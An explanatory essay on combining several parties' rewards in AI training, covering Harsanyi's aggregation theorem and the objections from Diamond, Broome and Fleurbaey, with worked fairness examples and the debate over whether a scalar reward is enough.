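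*APPA* (2026) compares several ways of combining groups' rewards when a model must reflect opinions from eight countries. In one of its two tasks, training with an adaptive combination raised the worst-served group's alignment score from between 0.66 and 0.72 to between 0.81 and 0.84 across three models. Training on the minimum reward made the groups' scores fairly equal, but both the worst-served group's score and the average were lower than under the adaptive method. Equal scores are therefore a poor measure of success by themselves, since a model can produce them by serving every group badly.

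Developers can also intervene earlier, when they collect feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare function to how well the training data represent different kinds of people, and uses it to decide whose judgements to collect next. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that two-way choices can mix up the preferences of different subpopulations, which is a reason to ask for three-way comparisons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a split vote may not reflect lasting differences between people, because a forced choice can hide answers such as "both are equally good". A max-min method that treated the split as evidence of a minority could protect a group that does not exist.

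*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies Nash welfare to a system that serves several users at once. It uses a simpler setting, in which the system learns only from comparisons between options and doesn't have to plan a long sequence of decisions.

Risk-aversion can be measured from the same data as fairness. If developers treat the reader of a response as a random draw from the population, CVaR at level τ is the average utility among the worst-served fraction τ of readers. Of the three summaries above, the medium one scores 1 at every τ, while the short and long ones score 0 up to τ = 2/3 and overtake it only above τ = 8/9. This CVaR is a fixed number for each response, so a reward model can represent it, whereas in general no such reward can represent the CVaR of a policy's return over many runs. Maximising CVaR across readers is equivalent to max-min over groups when all members of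 a group have the same utility and τ is no larger than the smallest group's share.

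## Is a weighted sum a limitation or the right rule for several parties?

A Markov reward can express only weighted sums of the parties' expected returns, which Skalse and Abate describe as a limitation. A long tradition in economics holds that a group ought to choose by a weighted sum. On that view, the restriction matches rational choice for a group and is not a defect.

### Harsanyi's argument

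The tradition goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem concerns someone who ranks options on behalf of a group. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state its three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the person has a utility function U whose expected value ranks the lotteries.
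- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so the group has a utility function W.
- The group respects unanimity, also called the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

It follows that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

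W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

By the first half of the unanimity premise, if two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, the group must rank them equally, so W depends only on the list of expected utilities. Because each person and the group follow expected utility, each values a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries at the average of their values. The function that takes the list to W must therefore take the average of two lists to the average of their W values, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. The second half of the unanimity premise then lets us choose positive weights.

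Suppose the group assigns 0 to the utilities (0, 0) for A and B, a to (1, 0) and b to (0, 1). By expected utility, a coin flip between the last two is worth (a + b)/2. Now add an option that gives A and B 0.5 each for certain. Both are indifferent between this option and the flip, so the group must be indifferent too. The equal division is therefore also worth (a + b)/2, with no extra value for being equal.

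Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 has the same structure as Harsanyi's theorem. Its condition that the ranking depends only on expected returns corresponds to unanimous indifference, and its assumption that some Markov reward reproduces the ranking corresponds to the assumption that the group's preferences follow expected utility. Theorem 1 still needed its own proof because, as Skalse and Abate point out, Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every lottery over them, whereas an environment can have infinitely many possible runs and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over those runs.

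Anyone who wants a group to favour equality therefore has to give up one of the two premises about the group. If the parties care only about their expected returns, the main options compare as follows:

| Rule | Group follows expected utility | Group respects unanimity | Favours equal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fairness in expectation, with the minimum | No | Yes, for strict preferences | Yes |
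| Outcome fairness, with the minimum | Yes | No | Yes |

The last rule breaks unanimity because it can choose the compromise (0.4, 0.4) over a coin flip that both parties would prefer.

Unanimity is also less compelling when the parties have different beliefs. In Critch's cake example, both parties prefer the bet to an equal split only because each expects to win at the other's expense. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. He proved in 1995 that the premises generally contradict each other if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. Critch's agent avoids the contradiction by using a separate set of probabilities to judge each party's interests.

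### A sum of what?

Harsanyi adds up utilities, which can differ from returns. If A and B each value a return at its square root, the returns (10, 0) have a total utility of 3.16 and (4, 4) a total of 4, so the sum of utilities is higher for the equal division. This example illustrates the standard utilitarian case for sharing, which is that a unit does more good for someone who has little.

On this reading, many fairness aims are compatible with Harsanyi's theorem because they still combine the parties' interests by a sum. Adding up the parties' square roots is a sound way to do this. The difficulty arises only when designers try to split each square root into per-step rewards. No Markov reward on the original states can do that, but a reward that depends on the stock can.

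Philosophers who give priority to the worse-off go further. They apply a concave function to the utilities themselves, so a gain matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, even when it benefits each person equally. This brings back the choice between averaging first and averaging last. Mongin and Pivato compare two coin flips:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility of each party | Average sum of square roots |
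|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 | 12 |
| Second | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 | 13 |

If priority applies to expected utilities, the first option is better because both parties have higher expected utility. If it applies to outcomes, the second is better because the worse-off party ends up with 25 instead of 9. A concave sum specifies how much priority to give the worse-off party, but not whether to apply it to expected utilities or to outcomes.

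The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem may not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose A prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Any utility function that represents this choice by expected utility must satisfy U(1000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0). This inequality only restates A's choice, and doesn't show that the second $500 benefits A more than the first. The weighted sum would then add up attitudes to risk rather than benefits. Mongin and Pivato reply that this shows only that the utilities might not measure welfare, and that further axioms could give them that meaning.

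The theorem does not determine the weights either. If designers double all of A's utilities and halve A's weight, the ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until they choose the units. One convention, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1. This treats a driver who can save at most one minute as having as much at stake as one who can save an hour. In Harsanyi's account, the group's preferences are one person's value judgements about social welfare, so two people who accept the theorem can choose different weights.

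### One kidney and two patients

The best-known objection to Harsanyi came from the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, presents it with a single kidney that would benefit either of two patients equally:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Give it to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Let the coin decide | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

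With equal weights, all three options have an expected sum of 1. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives B a fair chance, and concluded that a group need not follow expected utility. Mongin and Pivato note that preferring the coin violates not only the independence axiom but also statewise dominance, a much weaker principle. If it is equally good for A or B to get the kidney, then the three options are equally good after heads and equally good after tails, so they should be equally good overall. This argument is the economists' counterpart of the proof that no reward can rank a fair lottery above all its outcomes.

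Harsanyi responded in a 1975 article on whether welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality. He argued that a group should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice, but Sen replied that the example was meant to test those standards. Harsanyi also argued that the coin adds nothing because a lottery has already taken place. Before anyone knew who would be A and who would be B, each person had the same chance of being the one who gets the kidney. Later economists countered that a lottery over who one will be need not obey the same axioms as a lottery over what one will get.

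Defenders of the coin flip have proposed rules that can favor it. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal keep the unanimity premise but replace the weighted sum with a quadratic function of the parties' expected utilities. One such function, U_A + U_B + U_A × U_B, gives 1 to treating either patient for certain and 1.25 to the coin flip, so it ranks the flip higher. It also counts the total, and in the three-option example it would rank (0.4, 0.4) slightly below the extremes, at 0.96.

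Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that chances are themselves valuable, and that raising someone's chance from zero to a half is worth more than raising it from a half to certainty. If half a chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, the coin flip is worth 1.2 in total and giving the kidney to one patient outright is worth 1, so a plain sum ranks the coin flip higher. This proposal still adds up the patients' values, but it drops Harsanyi's premise that individuals follow expected utility.

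### Why not flip again?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, turns the example into a problem about time. A mother has one treat and two children, and prefers flipping a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The first child wins the flip, but the mother can still give the treat to either child or flip again. If flipping was better than an outright gift before the first flip, it seems to be better now too, and a mother who followed this reasoning would flip forever.

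Machina answers that the second child has already had a chance. The charge of inconsistency relies on what decision theorists call consequentialism, the view that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply that this assumption is essentially separability applied over time, and people with such preferences already reject separability. The argument from inconsistency therefore begs the question against them.

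Bradley and Stefánsson add that another flip would make the procedure unfair. If the mother flips again only when the first child wins, the second child's chance rises to ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and the first child's falls to ¼. This objection doesn't apply to a mother who would flip again whoever won, since both children would still have equal chances. But her reason for flipping again would apply after every flip, so neither child would ever get the treat.

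To behave like Machina's mother, an agent needs a record of whether the coin flip has happened and who won. If the state shows only that the agent still holds the treat, it is the same before and after the flip.

### Putting the coin into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome used such a record to defend expected utility. If it matters that a fair coin decided, then "A gets the treat after a fair flip" and "A gets the treat by decree" are different outcomes, and the group may value the first more. If it does, the coin leads to a better outcome whether it lands heads or tails, so statewise dominance no longer makes the options equal.

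This translates directly into a reward. Suppose the state records whether the agent has flipped a fair coin and whom the first flip named. The agent earns 1 for handing over the treat, plus 0.1 if it follows that flip and minus 0.1 if it goes against it:

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Give the treat to A without a flip | 1 |
| Flip and follow the coin | 1.1 |
| Flip, then give the treat to A regardless | 1 |
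| Choose at random without flipping the recorded coin | 1 |

A fair flip earns more reward than an outright gift, while a sham flip earns no bonus and flipping again adds nothing. As the last row shows, an agent that uses its own random numbers also earns no bonus, even though it gives both children the same chances as the coin does. Ranking the coin above the agent's random numbers is right if fairness requires a procedure that the children can check, but wrong if fairness concerns only their expected returns, in which case no other reward would fully correct it.

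Critics object that redescribing outcomes can make the independence axiom empty. Suppose we label every outcome with the lottery that produced it, and give each labelled outcome whatever value we want that lottery to have. The average value of a lottery's outcomes is then the value we chose, so any ranking with numerical scores can be written as expected utility. The axiom then rules out no such ranking, so it cannot support Harsanyi's conclusion. The labels also create impossible options, such as a lottery that is certain to produce the outcome "A gets the treat after a fair flip".

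Broome responds by distinguishing two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. This prevents arbitrary labels, but much of what the axiom seemed to settle now depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) traces the dispute to a similar question. If people's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what they ultimately want, and not just a means to good outcomes, the usual argument fails to show that they defeat their own ends.

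Reward designers face a restriction that philosophers do not, because a reward can depend only on what happens in the run. Designers can reward a recorded coin flip, but not what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way, since the policy is not part of the outcome. The limit on lotteries therefore still rules something out, however finely designers describe the states.

### Judging only what happens

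Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends outcome fairness against both Harsanyi and Diamond, and uses a climate example to argue against fairness in expectation. Suppose a change in climate will benefit either high or low latitudes, nobody knows which, and either result will be worse overall than no change. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, fairness in expectation treats the change as harmless, even though it is certain to make things worse overall.

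The three-option example has the same structure. The world without the change is (0.4, 0.4), and the change leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Both results have a lower minimum than 0.4, yet fairness in expectation ranks the gamble higher, 0.5 to 0.4. Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who shares the group's values and already knows which result will occur. The adviser would reject the gamble in either case, so the group can reject it without knowing the result.

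Diamond can reply that the adviser ignores the value of having had a chance. Fleurbaey answers, much as Broome does, that if that chance matters to people, their utilities should already include it. The argument for judging outcomes therefore works only if the description of outcomes leaves out nothing relevant.

Fleurbaey also rejects the usual sum of concave terms, because maximizing it can go against everyone's preferences when there is no inequality to prevent. Suppose A and B can both have 4 for certain, or toss one coin that gives both 9 or both nothing. They end up equal either way, and both prefer the coin because each expects 4.5 from it. But the sum of their square roots is 4 for the certain option and averages only 3 for the coin, so maximizing that sum means choosing the certain option.

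The remedy is to score each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, the amount that would be just as good if everyone received it. For a concave function φ that always rises, this is

φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n)

where φ⁻¹ reverses φ. The certain option then scores 4 and the coin 4.5. With the square root, the formula is the power mean with p = ½, and with the logarithm it is Nash welfare. The minimum also has the required property, since it gives x when everyone has x.

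Under outcome fairness, the exact form of a welfare function therefore matters, even between forms that rank guaranteed outcomes the same way. The product of two parties' returns and their geometric mean are two such forms. Suppose an agent can give both parties a guaranteed return of 5, or toss a coin that gives both 8 or both nothing. The expected product is 25 for the guaranteed option and 32 for the coin toss, so an agent maximizing it would gamble, even though this lowers each party's expected return from 5 to 4. The expected geometric mean is 5 for the guaranteed option and 4 for the coin toss, so an agent maximizing that would not gamble. Designers who use the product as the score for a run can therefore make an agent reckless.

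Fleurbaey acknowledges a practical drawback, that the equivalent makes it hard to evaluate one group of people separately from another. Suppose only A's return is at stake, with a choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 9 or nothing, while B's return is fixed. With the power mean at p = ½, the best choice depends on B:

| B's fixed return | Certain 4 for A | Gamble for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.125 |
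| 1 | 2.25 | 2.125 |

Under a rule that doesn't evaluate each party separately, a planner for future generations would have to know how well off the dead had been. A sum of concave terms avoids this, because the term for anyone the choice doesn't affect is the same under every option. The plain sum also evaluates parties separately, and it respects their shared attitude to risk when they are all in the same position, but it is indifferent to inequality. Designers who want a rule that takes inequality into account have to choose between those two properties.

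Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler combine the two kinds of fairness. Their rule uses several sets of weights on people and states, and scores an option by the lowest weighted average that any set gives. In Mongin and Pivato's example with four such sets, giving A the good outright scores 0.3, flipping a coin between A and B scores 0.4, and flipping a coin to give the good to both or neither scores 0.5. The rule therefore values a fair chance and also prefers equal outcomes. But it ranks the flip between A and B above both of the flip's possible outcomes, so no reward can reproduce the rule.

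### Is scalar reward enough?

AI researchers have also disputed whether a single number can guide an intelligent agent. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, for instance, might have to learn to recognise them, navigate to beaches, use tools and persuade people to help. They hold that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a general solution to maximising reward would also cover special cases such as multiple objectives.

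Peter Vamplew and co-authors reply in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022) that the pebble collector is a warning, because an agent rewarded only for pebbles has no reason to avoid harming people to get them. They argue that an aligned agent, meaning one that acts in people's interests, would also have to consider safety, law and ethics, and should receive a separate reward for each.

The impossibility theorems do not refute the first paper's main claim, which is about how intelligence arises. An agent could become highly intelligent by maximising a reward that expresses its users' idea of fairness badly. The theorems do raise a mathematical objection to the narrower claim that weighted combinations are enough, because under fairness in expectation there is not always a scalar reward that ranks all policies correctly.

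Many other arguments for vector rewards are about convenience. For instance, suppose an agent should maximise one objective provided that another reaches a target in the same run. A scalar reward that depends on the running totals can express this aim, though it may be awkward to learn from.

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) also respond to the claim that multi-objective learning is a special case. They propose a framework with a vector of rewards and a separate utility function, which becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if the vector has one entry and the utility function leaves it unchanged. Their framework is therefore formally more general. But designers can also turn any utility calculated separately for each run into a scalar reward by adding enough history to the state, so generality alone does not settle which approach to use.

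Vamplew and colleagues remark that designers could change an agent's reward so that it collects a certain amount and no more. That is true only if the state records how much the agent has collected, as the stock does for Ávila Pires and colleagues' apple collector.

The main practical benefit Vamplew and colleagues describe is learning many policies at once. In their example, a mining company must decide whether to risk breaking its supply contracts for a chance of a large find. Nobody knows how much a breach would damage its reputation, so the agent learns a good policy for each of many possible levels of damage, and the managers choose among the results. Conventional single-objective learning could also do this, contrary to what Vamplew and colleagues write, though less directly. The designers would give the network the assumed damage as an extra input and vary it during training. Keeping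 the rewards separate from the utility function has the advantage of letting the agent reuse the same experience for every level of damage, and change its behaviour without retraining when people's priorities change.

Separate rewards also make a system more transparent. A total of 8 could mean (4, 4) or (8, 0), and only the vector shows whether B got anything. This is a reason to store the parties' returns separately, even if designers train the agent on a scalar.

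The remaining disagreement is over who chooses the trade-off. With a scalar reward, engineers usually fix it before training. Vamplew and colleagues would leave the final choice to the user, who can first compare the policies and their results. This works well for a mining company with one management. When A and B are both users, they can compare the policies to see what they would give up under each compromise, but they still need a way to choose one.
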